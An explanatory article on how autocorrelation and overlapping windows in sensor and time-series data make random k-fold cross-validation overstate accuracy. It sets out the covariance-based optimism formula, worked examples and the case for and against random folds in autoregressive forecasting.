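# How temporal autocorrelation leaks information through random k-fold cross-validation and inflates reported accuracy

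## Cross-validation, time series and windows

Cross-validation is a family of methods that estimate how well a predictive model will perform on data that was not used to build it. An analyst divides the data into parts, trains the model on some of them, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every part has served as test data. In the most common version, random k-fold cross-validation, the analyst assigns data points to parts at random. Researchers use it on survey answers and medical records, and also on recordings from brains, motion sensors and industrial machinery, where each data point is a short stretch of one long signal. Two stretches from the same few seconds tend to look alike. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model may score well by matching near-copies, and the reported accuracy may exceed what it would reach on a new day or with a new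 person. Researchers disagree about how large this excess usually is and whether it always occurs.

### Why test on unseen data

Training and scoring a model on the same data gives an over-optimistic result, an observation that *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces to a 1931 paper by Larson. A program that stored every training example with its answer would score 100% on those examples and might be useless on any others. The simple remedy is to hold some data back, train on the rest and score the model on the held-out part.

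Holding data back is wasteful, though, especially when there is little of it, because each data point is used either to fit the model or to score it, but never both. Cross-validation uses every data point for both purposes at different times (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting*).

### Random k-fold, step by step

Take twelve data points, numbered in the order of recording, and let k be 3.

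1. Shuffle the numbers and deal them into three equal parts, or folds. One possible result is A = {7, 2, 11, 4}, B = {9, 1, 6, 12} and C = {3, 10, 5, 8}.
2. Train a model on the eight points in B and C. Test it on the four in A. Suppose it gets one wrong.
3. Discard that model. Train a fresh one on A and C and test it on B. Suppose it gets none wrong.
4. Train a third on A and B and test it on C. Suppose it gets two wrong.
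5. Pool the results: three errors in twelve, so the reported accuracy is 75%.

Let e(i) be the error on point i from the model that did not train on it. The cross-validation estimate is the average over all n points, (1/n) × [e(1) + … + e(n)]. Analysts often set k to 5 or 10. Setting k equal to n gives leave-one-out, which tests on one point at a time and requires training n models.

The shuffle in step 1 is optional. Arlot and Celisse's formal definition requires only that the data be divided into parts of roughly equal size, and Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, remark that shuffling is common practice but not intrinsic to the method. Without shuffling, each fold of a time series is an unbroken stretch, and the procedure becomes blocked cross-validation.

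### What the score assumes

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) state the usual assumption that the n data points and the future case of interest are all independent draws from a single probability distribution P. Statisticians call such draws "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Each data point is a pair (X, Y) of features and answer.

Under that assumption, held-out and future points are both drawn from P independently of the training data. A model therefore has the same expected error on both, so its error on held-out points can be used to estimate its error on future ones. A small mismatch remains because each fold's model trains on fewer points than the final model will.

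Time can break either part of the assumption. Independence fails if knowing one point helps predict another better than P alone would. Identical distribution fails if future cases come from a distribution other than P, as when a model trained on one group of people is used on others. So P should describe the situation in which the model is meant to be used, whether that is a gap in the same recording, a later day or a new person.

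Cross-validation has limitations even when the data are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression, it estimates the average error of models fitted to many training sets of the same kind, rather than the error of the particular model in hand. The usual error bars also tend to be too narrow. In one of their simulations, with 90 independent data points and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. These limitations are separate from the problems specific to time series.

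*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) judges random folds adequate for typical benchmark data without temporal structure, and many data sets are of this kind. The paper reports a scan of 1,853 data sets from OpenML, a public benchmarking repository. Only 129 had column names suggesting time, and after false positives such as "hours-per-week" were removed, only 14 non-financial data sets had genuine timestamps. This may help explain why random shuffling became a default.

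### Autocorrelation

In fold A of the twelve-point example, the model was tested on points whose immediate neighbors were in its training set. It had trained on points 6 and 8 before predicting point 7, and on 1 and 3 before predicting 2, and the same was true for points 4 and 11. This doesn't matter if the numbers are arbitrary labels for twelve unrelated patients, but it may matter a lot if they mark successive moments in one recording. How much it matters depends on autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and itself at an earlier time.

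Write x(t) for the value at time t and h for the lag, the number of steps between two values. The autocorrelation at lag h is

ρ(h) = Cov(x(t), x(t − h)) / Var(x(t)).

The formula makes sense only for a weakly stationary series. Penn State's *Time Series Basics*, a course text, defines this as a series whose mean and variance are constant and whose covariance at each lag is the same everywhere in the series. A steady upward trend violates this condition. Cerqueira and colleagues treat stationarity as the time-series counterpart of "identically distributed".

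The simplest model with autocorrelation is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

x(t) = δ + φ·x(t − 1) + w(t).

Each value is a constant δ, plus a fraction φ of the previous value, plus fresh random noise w(t) that is independent of everything before it. Stationarity requires φ to lie between −1 and 1. To find the autocorrelation, set the mean to zero, multiply both sides by x(t − h) and take averages. The noise term vanishes, because new noise is unrelated to old values. What remains is that the covariance at lag h equals φ times the covariance at lag h − 1. Applying this h times gives

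ρ(h) = φ^h.

With φ = 0.9, the autocorrelation is 0.90 at lag 1, about 0.35 at lag 10 and about 0.005 at lag 50. Neighbouring values are nearly interchangeable, while values fifty steps apart are practically unrelated. The duration of fifty steps depends on the sampling rate, and is one second for a sensor that takes 50 readings a second. Raising φ to 0.99 makes the correlation decay roughly ten times more slowly, so it is still about 0.61 at lag 50.

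Real series seldom follow the AR(1) formula closely. Penn State's example is the yearly number of earthquakes above magnitude 7.0 over 99 years. The measured autocorrelation at lag 1 is 0.54. Under AR(1), it would fall to 0.29 at lag 2 and less than 0.05 at lag 5, but the measured values are 0.42 and 0.24. When correlation decays this slowly, it is harder to tell how far apart two points must be to be treated as independent.

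### From a recording to a data set

Most classifiers work on windows, short stretches of a recording that each become one data point (EEG researchers call them epochs). An analyst chooses a window length L and a step s, both in samples. The first window starts at sample 1, the next at sample 1 + s, and so on. The analyst then reduces each window to a list of features, such as its mean, variance or strength at various frequencies, and attaches a label for what was happening at the time.

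A widely used example is the dataset from *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, 2013). Thirty volunteers wore a phone at the waist while they walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope took 50 readings a second, and the experimenters labelled the activities by hand from video. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, each window holds 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, and yields 561 features. Consecutive windows overlap by half.

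Window overlap is the share of raw samples that two consecutive windows have in common:

overlap = (L − s) / L.

Here L = 128 and s = 64, so the overlap is 64/128, or 50%. One minute of walking at this rate is 3,000 samples, enough for 45 windows. Window 20 shares its first 64 samples with window 19 and its last 64 with window 21. It shares none with windows 18 or 22, which start 128 samples away. Each window therefore overlaps two others, except the first and last, which overlap one each, so the minute contains 44 overlapping pairs.

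The analyst chooses the step, and small steps are tempting because they make a data set look bigger. The same minute gives 23 windows at a step of 128 and 2,873 at a step of 1, but the extra windows add almost no new information. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate a person walking in a disused mine from a phone's magnetic readings, using windows of up to 700 samples and steps from 1 to 100. The last two rows below use the smallest and largest of these steps.

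| Window length L | Step s | Overlap | Other windows sharing samples with one in mid-recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 0% | 0 |
| 128 | 64 | 50% | 2 |
| 128 | 32 | 75% | 6 |
| 700 | 100 | 85.7% | 12 |
| 700 | 1 | 99.86% | 1,398 |

Forecasters also build their data sets from overlapping windows, though they rarely call them that. Cerqueira and colleagues describe the standard method, in which each row holds the last p values of a series as features and the next value as the answer. With p = 3, one row uses values 1, 2 and 3 to predict value 4, and the next uses 2, 3 and 4 to predict value 5. In the terms above, this is a window of four samples with a step of one, which gives an overlap of 75%. Unlike the label "walking", which stays the same for a whole minute, a forecaster's answer changes with every row.

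### Three ways for windows to be related

Two windows can resemble each other because they contain the same raw samples, even if the signal is pure noise. In a series with no autocorrelation, the correlation between the averages of two windows equals the fraction of samples they share, so half-overlapping windows correlate at 0.5. Windows that start at least one window length, L, apart share no samples. Splitting the data at a single point in time does not quite eliminate shared samples between training and test sets. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, warns that sliding windows can straddle the boundary between training and test periods.

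A recording can drift slowly as a sensor warms up, a strap slips or the wearer tires. Two windows from the same ten minutes then share a background state that windows from the next morning lack, even if the two have no samples in common. Discarding overlapping windows does not remove this dependence. An AR(1) process with φ = 0.9 is a poor model of it, because drift can last minutes or hours longer than the correlation in such a process.

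Samples can also resemble each other because they come from the same person or device. Someone's gait is recognisable on Monday and on Friday, and Platte and colleagues note that the magnetometers in different phones give systematically different readings at the same spot. No time gap between training and test data, however long, removes this resemblance. Only grouped cross-validation stops it from leaking information, by keeping all the data from one person or device on the same side of the split. Anguita and colleagues split their data this way, using 70% of the volunteers for training and the other 30% for testing.

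Two overlapping windows also share a drift state, a wearer and a phone, which makes the effects of these relations hard to separate. In the mine, 112 matched model configurations had a median precision (the share of a model's predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over locations) of 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 on a phone absent from training, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person were new. The fall from 0.992 to 0.532 combines the effect of removing shared samples with the effect of testing on a new person. The 0.797 doesn't isolate the effect of the phone either, because the phones were carried together in one bracket, so holding out a phone can still leave data from the same walk in the training set.

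Leakage is information about the test data that reaches the model in training but would be absent in the intended use, so whether a resemblance between training and test data counts as leakage depends on that use. A model for a watch that learns its owner's gait can fairly be tested on the same person it was trained on. In a product for strangers, the same advantage would raise the reported score above the score to expect in use, and the difference between the two is called optimism.

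### Two views of random folds

Both sides of the argument cite the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims* (2026), an audit of a model that detects holes in pipes, adopts the view that putting windows from one recording in both the training and test sets violates the conditions that make cross-validation valid. On this view, a random-fold score on such data is not evidence of the claimed ability, and the test set should consist of whole stretches of a recording, or all the data from particular people or devices.

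In the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, Bergmeir sets out the other view, that random folds estimate error accurately for models that predict a series purely from its own past, as long as the fitted model's errors are uncorrelated. On this view, correlation in the raw data does not by itself invalidate a score. The things to check are whether the model's errors are correlated and in what use the score is meant to predict performance.

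## The case against random folds: how neighbouring windows leak

It is easy to show that, with random folds, the training set contains windows closely related to almost every test window, but harder to show that this inflates the score, because a related window in training does no harm by itself. In bad cases, the inflation can be large enough to make a worthless predictor look good.

### How often a neighbour lands in training

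Take a window in the middle of a long recording, and suppose the analyst deals all the windows at random into k equal folds. An adjacent window stays out of training only if it lands in the same fold as the test window, which happens with probability about 1/k. (The exact figure is a little lower, since the test window already fills one place in that fold.) Both adjacent windows stay out with probability about 1/k², so

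P(at least one adjacent window in training) = 1 − 1/k².

With k = 5 this is 96%, and with k = 10 it is 99%. In leave-one-out it is a certainty.

The nearest training window is more than j steps away only if all 2j windows within j steps of the test window share its fold, which has probability 1/k^(2j). With five folds, the average distance to the nearest training window is 25/24, or 1.04 steps. A five-fold score on such data therefore measures almost entirely how well the model does when the training set contains the window just before or just after the test window.

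The same arithmetic applies to a trial, one continuous stretch of an experiment under a single condition. If a trial yields m windows, an average of (m − 1)(1 − 1/k) other windows from the same trial are in training when one of them is tested. The probability that none are is about 1/k^(m−1). In *Optimization of Real-Time EEG Artifact Removal and Emotion Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction*, Val-Calvo, Álvarez-Sánchez and colleagues (2019) cut brain recordings of people watching 15 emotional videos, each about three minutes long, into six-second windows without overlap. This gave 435 windows, or 29 per video. With five random folds, a typical test window would have about 22 other windows from the same video in training, and the chance of there being none would be less than one in 10^19. Random folds can't show how a model would do on a new video, because they practically never hold out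 a whole video.

### The covariance term

For squared error, a few lines of algebra give the size of the optimism. Suppose the answer for window i is

y(i) = f(x(i)) + ε(i),

where x(i) stands for the window's features, f is the real relation between features and answer, and ε(i) is everything else that affects the answer. Call ε the noise, and let it have mean zero and variance σ². It need not be random static. A slow drift that the features do not capture is part of it.

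Now take a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers,

ŷ(i) = Σ w(i,j)·y(j),

with weights that may depend on the features but not on the answers. This covers a good deal of ground. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, list least squares, ridge regression, smoothing splines, Gaussian process regression and kernel regression among the methods of this form.

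Subtracting the prediction from the answer gives

y(i) − ŷ(i) = B(i) + ε(i) − Σ w(i,j)·ε(j),

where B(i) = f(x(i)) − Σ w(i,j)·f(x(j)) is the error that would remain if there were no noise at all. Square both sides and average over the noise, holding the features fixed. Products of B(i) with noise vanish because the noise averages zero, which leaves

expected squared error = B(i)² + σ² + Var[Σ w(i,j)·ε(j)] − 2 Σ w(i,j)·Cov[ε(i), ε(j)].

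The second term is the noise in the test answer, and the third is the noise that the prediction inherits from the training answers. The last term is the one that causes trouble. If the test window's noise is correlated with the noise in training windows that carry positive weight, the term is negative and the measured error falls. On a fresh recording with independent noise the term is zero. As long as the other three terms are the same in both settings, the optimism is exactly

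2 Σ w(i,j)·Cov[ε(i), ε(j)].

With independent noise this is zero, and random folds are fine.

The expression also explains why holding a point out works when the noise is independent. A model tested on its own training data gives each point some weight in its own prediction, and a point's noise is perfectly correlated with itself. Cross-validation sets that weight to zero, which is enough because no other training point's noise is correlated with the test point's. With autocorrelated noise, neighbouring training points have noise correlated with the test point's, and they keep their weight in its prediction.

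Rabinowicz and Rosset derive this result in matrix form and use it to correct the score by estimating the covariance and adding it back to the measured error. They tested the correction on 400 simulated observations in eight groups, with random effects shared within each group. The true error for an observation from a new group was 60.00. The corrected estimate averaged 60.09 when the variances were known and 60.14 when they had to be estimated, while ordinary cross-validation was biased. The corrected estimates had a standard deviation of 12 to 13, so an estimate from a single data set is less reliable than these averages suggest. The correction also requires a decent model of the correlation, which many people working with sensor data do not have.

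### A predictor with nothing to predict

An extreme case shows how large the term can get. Let the answer be pure autoregressive noise with φ = 0.9 and variance σ², so there is no relation f to learn. The only feature is the sensor's temperature, which rises slowly during the recording, independently of the answer. The model is a nearest-neighbour predictor, which finds the training point with the closest temperature and copies its answer.

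Because temperature rises steadily, the point with the closest temperature is also the closest in time. If the adjacent point is in training, it gets a weight of 1 and everything else gets 0. B is zero, so the formula gives

σ² + σ² − 2φσ² = 2σ²(1 − φ) = 0.2σ².

Such scores are usually reported as R², which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the answers. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. Here R² is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In 4% of cases, five random folds leave both adjacent points out of training, but accounting for this lowers R² only to 0.79.

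On a fresh recording, the sensor warms up again and the model copies the answer from the training point with the closest temperature, but the noise at that point is unrelated to the noise in the new recording. The mean squared error is therefore 2σ², which is worse than always guessing the average. R² is −1, whereas random folds gave about 0.8.

For points later in the same recording, R² falls somewhere in between. The nearest training point is the last one, h steps back, and R² is 2 × 0.9^h − 1, which is 0.8 one step ahead, 0.06 six steps ahead, and negative from the seventh step on. The 0.8 from random folds correctly measures how well the model fills in one missing reading when it has the readings around it, but it is misleading when reported as the ability to predict the quantity from temperature.

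### Test inputs that sit too close

The covariance term needs shared noise. Random folds can flatter a model without any, through the term B(i)².

Suppose the noise is independent with variance 0.1, and the answer rises by 1 for each unit of the feature x. A nearest-neighbour model that copies the answer from a training point at distance d has an expected squared error of d² + 0.2. If the data come from ten people, and each person's windows lie within about 0.1 of one another, random folds leave a held-out window with a training window about 0.1 away, and the expected error is about 0.21. If a new person's windows lie a full unit away from anyone in the training set, the error is 1.2, nearly six times as large. The noise covariance is zero in both cases. The model did learn a real relationship, but random folds tested it only close to the training data.

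A correction for correlated noise does not fix this. Rabinowicz and Rosset assume that the features of every data point, old and new, are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, the bias and variance terms are equal on both sides and cancel. Windows from one recording violate the assumption because their features are autocorrelated too. Rabinowicz and Rosset acknowledge that their theorems do not cover a shift in the features, such as when predicting beyond the period of the data, and that this case needs further research.

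Overlapping windows can leak information through both their inputs and their labels. Their shared readings make the test inputs similar to the training inputs. If the label is also an average over the window, such as mean heart rate, the training and test labels share some of the same measurement noise.

### When the label belongs to the whole trial

Most of the work on windowed recordings is classification, and there the answer is a label such as "walking" or "sad film". Labels have no noise in the everyday sense, but the argument carries over. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the covariance result to any learning model and to the common measures of classification error. For two classes coded 0 and 1, a prediction ŷ is wrong when ŷ − (2ŷ − 1)·y equals 1 and right when it equals 0. Taking averages, and again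 assuming that test features come from the same distribution in both settings, the optimism in the error rate is

2 × [Cov(ŷ, y) in the folds − Cov(ŷ, y) in use].

If two classes are equally common and a model is perfect in the folds but at chance on new trials, the covariance is 1/4 in the folds and 0 on new trials. The formula then gives an optimism of 1/2, which matches the difference between 0% error in the folds and 50% error on new trials.

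Such a model is easy to build. Every trial has some signature unrelated to its class: the electrodes have dried a little since the last one, or the strap sits a centimetre lower. All the windows in the trial carry the signature, and all of them have the same label. A model that can match a test window to its siblings can therefore read off the class without knowing anything about walking or sadness. Suppose it finds the right trial with probability q and otherwise lands on a random one. With C equally common classes, its accuracy in the folds is roughly

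q + (1 − q)/C.

With q = 0.9, this is 95% for two classes and about 92% for six. A new trial has no siblings in the training set, so accuracy drops to 1/C, which is 50% for two classes and about 17% for six. Real data sets also contain some genuine class information, so accuracy on new trials will usually be higher than 1/C, but you can't tell how much higher from the random-fold score alone.

Val-Calvo and colleagues make this argument for EEG emotion recognition. They describe the signal as homogeneous within a trial and heterogeneous between trials, and conclude that standard cross-validation schemes for classifiers are unsuitable because they assume independent samples. They assume this homogeneity and do not measure it. There is direct evidence for motion sensors. *Let's (not) stick together* (2015) used two activity-recognition data sets to compare random cross-validation with a scheme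 designed to remove the effect of adjacent segments. Performance fell significantly under the second scheme across a range of features and classifiers, most of all for prolonged, repetitive activities. In theory, the effect should be largest for these activities, because a long bout of cycling, for example, produces many neighbouring windows with the same label, and each turn of the pedals produces a similar signal.

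When observations are related in several ways, how much of the covariance is bias depends on how the model will be used. Yuval and Rosset consider data where each observation depends on a person and a day. If the model will predict for the same people on new days, only the covariance from the shared day is bias, but if it will predict for new people on new days, all of it is.

### Why flexible models gain most

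The weights w(i,j) in the covariance term depend on the model, so leakage can inflate the scores of two models by very different amounts, even on the same folds. Suppose the model in the pure-noise example with φ = 0.9 averages the answers of several nearest training points instead of copying one. The formula gives the following values for a test point in mid-recording, with all its neighbours in training and the same weights applied to a fresh recording.

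| Training points averaged | R² with neighbours in training | R² on a fresh recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 2 (one on each side) | 0.90 | −0.91 |
| 20 | 0.64 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| All 999 others | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Random folds inflate accuracy most for models that give most of their weight to the training points closest to the test point. A model that averages over all the training points gains almost nothing, because hundreds of them are unrelated to the test point. Deep decision trees, and neural networks trained until they fit every training window, probably behave more like the top rows of the table, while a regression with a handful of coefficients behaves more like the bottom rows. Comparisons under random folds therefore favour flexible methods, and when a paper finds a nearest-neighbour classifier or a deep network far ahead of a linear model, part of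 the gap may be due to leakage.

Leakage also affects simple models. Rabinowicz and Rosset simulated data with groups and subgroups, where the task was to predict for a new subgroup of a known group. They compared a linear mixed model, which estimates a separate offset for each group, with generalised least squares, which fits only coefficients common to all the data. Cross-validation was too optimistic for both, though much less so for generalised least squares. Even common coefficients slightly fit the chance features of the particular groups in the data, and the held-out points share those features.

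### Tuning on a leaky score

The table shows that the leak can also lead an analyst to choose a bad model. An analyst who doesn't know how many neighbours to average will normally try several values and keep the one with the best cross-validation score, which here is 2. On a fresh recording, the best value in the table is all 999, and the last four rows rank in exactly the reverse order. Testing the chosen model afterwards on a test set free of the leak will correct the reported score, but the analyst will still have chosen the wrong number of neighbours.

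Statisticians studied this problem decades ago in a simpler setting, fitting a smooth curve to noisy readings taken at regular times. A kernel smoother estimates the curve at each moment by averaging the readings within some distance of it, called the bandwidth. A bandwidth that is too wide flattens real features of the curve, and one that is too narrow fits the noise. The obvious way to choose the bandwidth is to minimise the leave-one-out error.

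Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, proved that with enough positive correlation and a long enough series, this procedure selects a curve that runs through nearly every data point. The amount of correlation required is small. For first-order autoregressive noise and a standard kernel (the Epanechnikov, whose weights follow a parabola), a correlation of 0.164 between neighbouring errors is sufficient. The reason lies in the covariance term. When the correlation passes the threshold, and the bandwidth is in the range where noise dominates the error, the expected cross-validation score is approximately

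σ² + c/(nh),

where n is the number of readings, h is the bandwidth and c is a negative constant. The score therefore keeps improving as h shrinks towards zero.

Hart also explains this more intuitively. Cross-validation rewards accurate prediction of the held-out reading, and when the noise is correlated, the neighbouring errors help predict that reading. For autoregressive noise, the best prediction is the underlying curve plus φ/(1 + φ²) times the sum of the two adjacent errors. With φ = 0.9 that multiplier is 0.497, so the best prediction adds almost exactly the average of the two errors to the curve. Averaging two neighbours came out best in the table above because it is a nearly perfect way to fill in missing points, even though that was not the task.

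The effect can appear even in short series. In *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, De Brabanter and colleagues (2011) generated 200 readings from a known curve and added four versions of the same noise, each more strongly correlated than the last. They then chose the bandwidth by ordinary cross-validation and by their own version, which corrects for correlation.

| Correlation between adjacent errors | Bandwidth, ordinary cross-validation | Bandwidth, corrected |
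|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

The readings were 0.005 apart, so the bandwidth fell from 18 times the spacing to less than one and a half times. It should have grown, because correlated readings contain less independent information and a smoother has to average over more of them to cancel the noise. In large samples, the best bandwidth for positively correlated noise is [1 + 2Σρ(k)]^(1/5) times the best bandwidth for independent noise, where the sum of the autocorrelations ρ(k) is over all lags k. For φ = 0.9, this factor is about 1.8.

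Hart's simulations show the same divergence with a related criterion that assumes uncorrelated noise. With 300 readings and a correlation of 0.7, the best bandwidth averaged 0.1405, but the criterion selected 0.0083 in all 100 simulated data sets. With uncorrelated noise, it came within about 4% of the best value on average. Hart also smoothed an index of European wheat prices from 1500 to 1869. Two models of the correlation gave bandwidths of 24 and 37 years, while assuming independence gave 2.1 years. Hart remarks that the rough curve from the 2.1-year bandwidth would be useful for estimating missing values, though it does not describe the long-run trend.

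Other researchers found the same behaviour with other tools. *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors*, a review by Opsomer, Wang and Yang (2001), covers kernel methods, smoothing splines and wavelets, and describes how several popular automatic methods for choosing how much to smooth break down. The dissertation *Smoothing data with correlated errors* reports that the standard techniques smooth too little when the correlations sum to a positive number and too much when the sum is negative. With negative correlation, a high neighbour makes the test point likely to be low, and the covariance term changes sign, so random folds can make a model look worse than it is. The drifts and shared signatures of concern in windowed recordings mostly produce positive correlation.

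One early remedy was to leave a small gap around the test point. Chu and Marron (1991), in *Comparison of Two Bandwidth Selectors with Dependent Errors*, analysed a version of cross-validation that drops the l readings on either side as well as the test point itself. De Brabanter and colleagues show that this removes the first l autocovariances from the bias and leaves the rest. For autoregressive noise with coefficient φ, the fraction of the bias that remains is φ^l. With φ = 0.9, dropping ten readings on each side leaves 35% of the bias, and it takes 44 to get below 1%. The right gap therefore depends on how long the correlation lasts, a point that Hall, Lahiri and Polzehl (1995) develop formally.

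These thresholds probably don't carry over directly to a classifier. In the smoothing problem, time is the only input, so the input always shows which readings are adjacent. A classifier receives features of each window and can exploit adjacency only as far as those features reveal it. But tuning a classifier is much like choosing a bandwidth. The number of neighbours, the depth of a tree, the penalty on large coefficients and the number of training passes all control how closely a model follows individual training points. If random folds give better scores to models that follow those points too closely, a search over these settings will tend to select ones that overfit.

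It is less clear how often this drift changes which model is chosen. In simulations by Rabinowicz and Rosset, correcting the score led to better choices among linear mixed models but made no difference among generalised least-squares models. In their test on real shop purchases, which aimed to predict spending by new customers, the corrected score correctly favoured a model that used only the product category. Ordinary cross-validation favoured a larger model that included details such as age, gender and marital status. Those details stay the same across a customer's purchases, so they may have helped the model identify customers already in the training set, just as a trial's signature identifies the trial.

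### What has to be true for a leak

Random folds inflate a score when several conditions hold together. The pure-noise example meets all of them, and changing any one removes most or all of the inflation.

1. Relatives of the test point are in training. If the analyst discards everything within 50 steps of it, the remaining correlation is about 0.005 and the score falls to its true level.
2. The relatives resemble the test point in a way that helps with the answer, through shared noise, a shared label or unusually close inputs. With φ = 0, the nearest-neighbour model scores −1 in the folds as well.
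3. The features let the model find the relatives. Replace temperature with a random number, and the model copies from a random moment in the recording. In a recording of 1,000 points, R² is then about −0.96.
4. The model gives the relatives substantial weight. The average of all 999 other points scores 0.02 in the folds and −0.02 on fresh data.
5. The intended use will not supply relatives of the same kind. For someone who wants to fill in single missing readings, 0.8 is the right number.

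Random folds practically guarantee the first condition when neighbouring points are related, and nearest-neighbour methods and many flexible models meet the fourth. The others depend on the data and on the purpose of the model. The covariance term depends on the noise that the features cannot explain, which is why Bergmeir's exception requires uncorrelated errors.

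## The case for random folds: uncorrelated errors and matching uses

Researchers defend random folds on two grounds. The first is the result behind Bergmeir's exception for forecasting models with uncorrelated errors. That result is narrow and mostly sound. The second is that a split is right or wrong only for a particular use, and random folds are right for some uses. This argument is correct and applies to models of every kind, but few published scores can rely on it.

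### Forecasting a series from its own past

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that standard k-fold cross-validation works for purely autoregressive models as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. The only inputs to these models are the last p values of the series. The errors are uncorrelated, for example, when a model "nests" a more appropriate one, or contains it as a special case. If two past values are enough to predict a series, a model with five lags nests the two-lag model, because setting the other three coefficients to zero gives the two-lag model. The five-lag model's errors are then uncorrelated, and any overfitting from the extra coefficients will show up in the held-out error. In a simulation study and a real-data example, k-fold compared favourably with testing on the end of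 the series and with non-dependent cross-validation, which discards the data around each test point.

The claim became narrower between the 2015 working paper and the 2018 publication. The abstract of *A Note on the Validity of Cross-Validation for Evaluating Time Series Prediction* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2015) states that the usual machine-learning setup for forecasting makes k-fold possible, and mentions no condition on the errors. The 2018 abstract limits the result to purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. Anyone who cites the paper to support random folds for time series in general is relying on something closer to the 2015 wording.

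The pure-noise series from the previous section, with φ = 0.9, shows how the result can hold. A model given only the sensor's temperature had an R² of 0.8 in random folds and −1 on a fresh recording. If the model is given the previous value x(t − 1) instead, the best prediction is 0.9·x(t − 1), and the error is the fresh noise w(t), which has 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance of the series. R² is therefore about 0.81 both in random folds and for one-step predictions on a fresh recording. Random folds are accurate even for a nearest-neighbour model that matches rows on the previous value. Its error is the difference between two unrelated noise terms, so in a long recording its R² is about 0.62 in both settings.

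The series is as autocorrelated as before, but the model now accounts for the autocorrelation, so the errors of neighbouring rows are no longer correlated.

### The held-out answer is still in the training data

This may seem doubtful, because random folds usually leave the held-out value in the training data as an input. With p = 3, value 10 is the answer in one row and an input in the rows that predict values 11, 12 and 13. With five random folds, holding out the row for value 10 leaves at least one of the other three rows in training about 99% of the time.

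But the regression uses the row for value 11 only to learn how x(10) affects x(11). It predicts x(10) by applying the learned rule to x(9), x(8) and x(7), not by looking up x(10) in that row. Only information about w(10), the fresh noise at that moment, could improve on the correct rule. The answers in the later rows contain w(11), w(12) and w(13), which are unrelated to w(10), so the covariance term from the previous section is zero.

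This argument has a gap, because the covariance formula held the features fixed while the noise varied. That is impossible in an autoregression, where w(10) is part of x(10) and x(10) is a feature in later rows. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows that this dependence leaves a bias. Its counterexample is an AR(1) process whose errors average zero given everything that came before. Even when the analyst fits the correct model, the leave-one-out prediction is in general correlated with the held-out error. For intuition, suppose w(10) is unusually large. This makes x(10) extreme, so the row that predicts x(11) has an extreme input, and such rows have the most influence on a fitted line. The line used to predict x(10) therefore depends slightly on x(10) itself.

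The bias vanishes as the series grows, because the estimated coefficients converge to fixed values that no single row can change. It is also zero for the last point in Lusompa's example, since that value is not an input to any other row. The note shows that the forecasting result is only approximate in short series, but it does not show that the approximation is poor, and it gives no figure for the bias in a series of, say, 50 points. It is mainly about choosing between models, where even a small bias can change the ranking if it differs between candidates. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* that large-sample theory supports both ordinary and specialised cross-validation for serially dependent data, but overlooks the effect of sampling variability on accuracy.

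Both caveats matter most in short series, which is also where advocates of k-fold most want to use it. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) recommend k-fold for short series because forward validation would train its first models on very little data. For longer series, they usually prefer forward validation.

### Missing lags and the residual test

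Leaving out a lag that matters is a more serious problem. Consider

x(t) = 0.9·x(t − 2) + w(t),

where each value depends on the value two steps back and not on the one in between. A model with x(t − 1) as its only input learns nothing useful. Its errors are essentially the series itself, with a correlation of 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at four. Training rows now contain noise related to the noise in the held-out answer, and a model that gives those rows enough weight will score too well. Adding x(t − 2) to the inputs leaves only w(t) in the error and removes the problem.

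Including too many lags in an autoregressive model is safer than including too few. In *lassopack*, which describes software for regularised regression, Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019) conclude from the forecasting result that analysts can use k-fold cross-validation on autoregressive models that overfit, provided nothing else is badly wrong with them, because such models have uncorrelated errors.

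To find out whether a model has too few lags, Hewamalage and colleagues advise applying the Ljung–Box test to its out-of-sample residuals, the differences between the held-out values and the predictions. The test combines the first m autocorrelations of the residuals, r(1) to r(m), into one number,

Q = n(n + 2) × [r(1)²/(n − 1) + r(2)²/(n − 2) + … + r(m)²/(n − m)],

where n is the number of residuals. If the residuals are uncorrelated, Q averages about m. With m = 4, a value above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level. For 100 residuals from the model with the missing lag, using the correlations above, Q is about 154. A significant result means that the model has not used all the information in the past values. The analyst should then improve the model, which is worth doing anyway, before trusting the score.

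*k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents an R function that runs the cross-validation and the test together, using 10 folds and 24 lags by default. They say that if the test is significant, the cross-validated errors can be too low and should not be used. A post announcing the function, R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), omits the condition that the test checks and gives the rule that cross-validation suits any model whose predictors are lagged values of the response.

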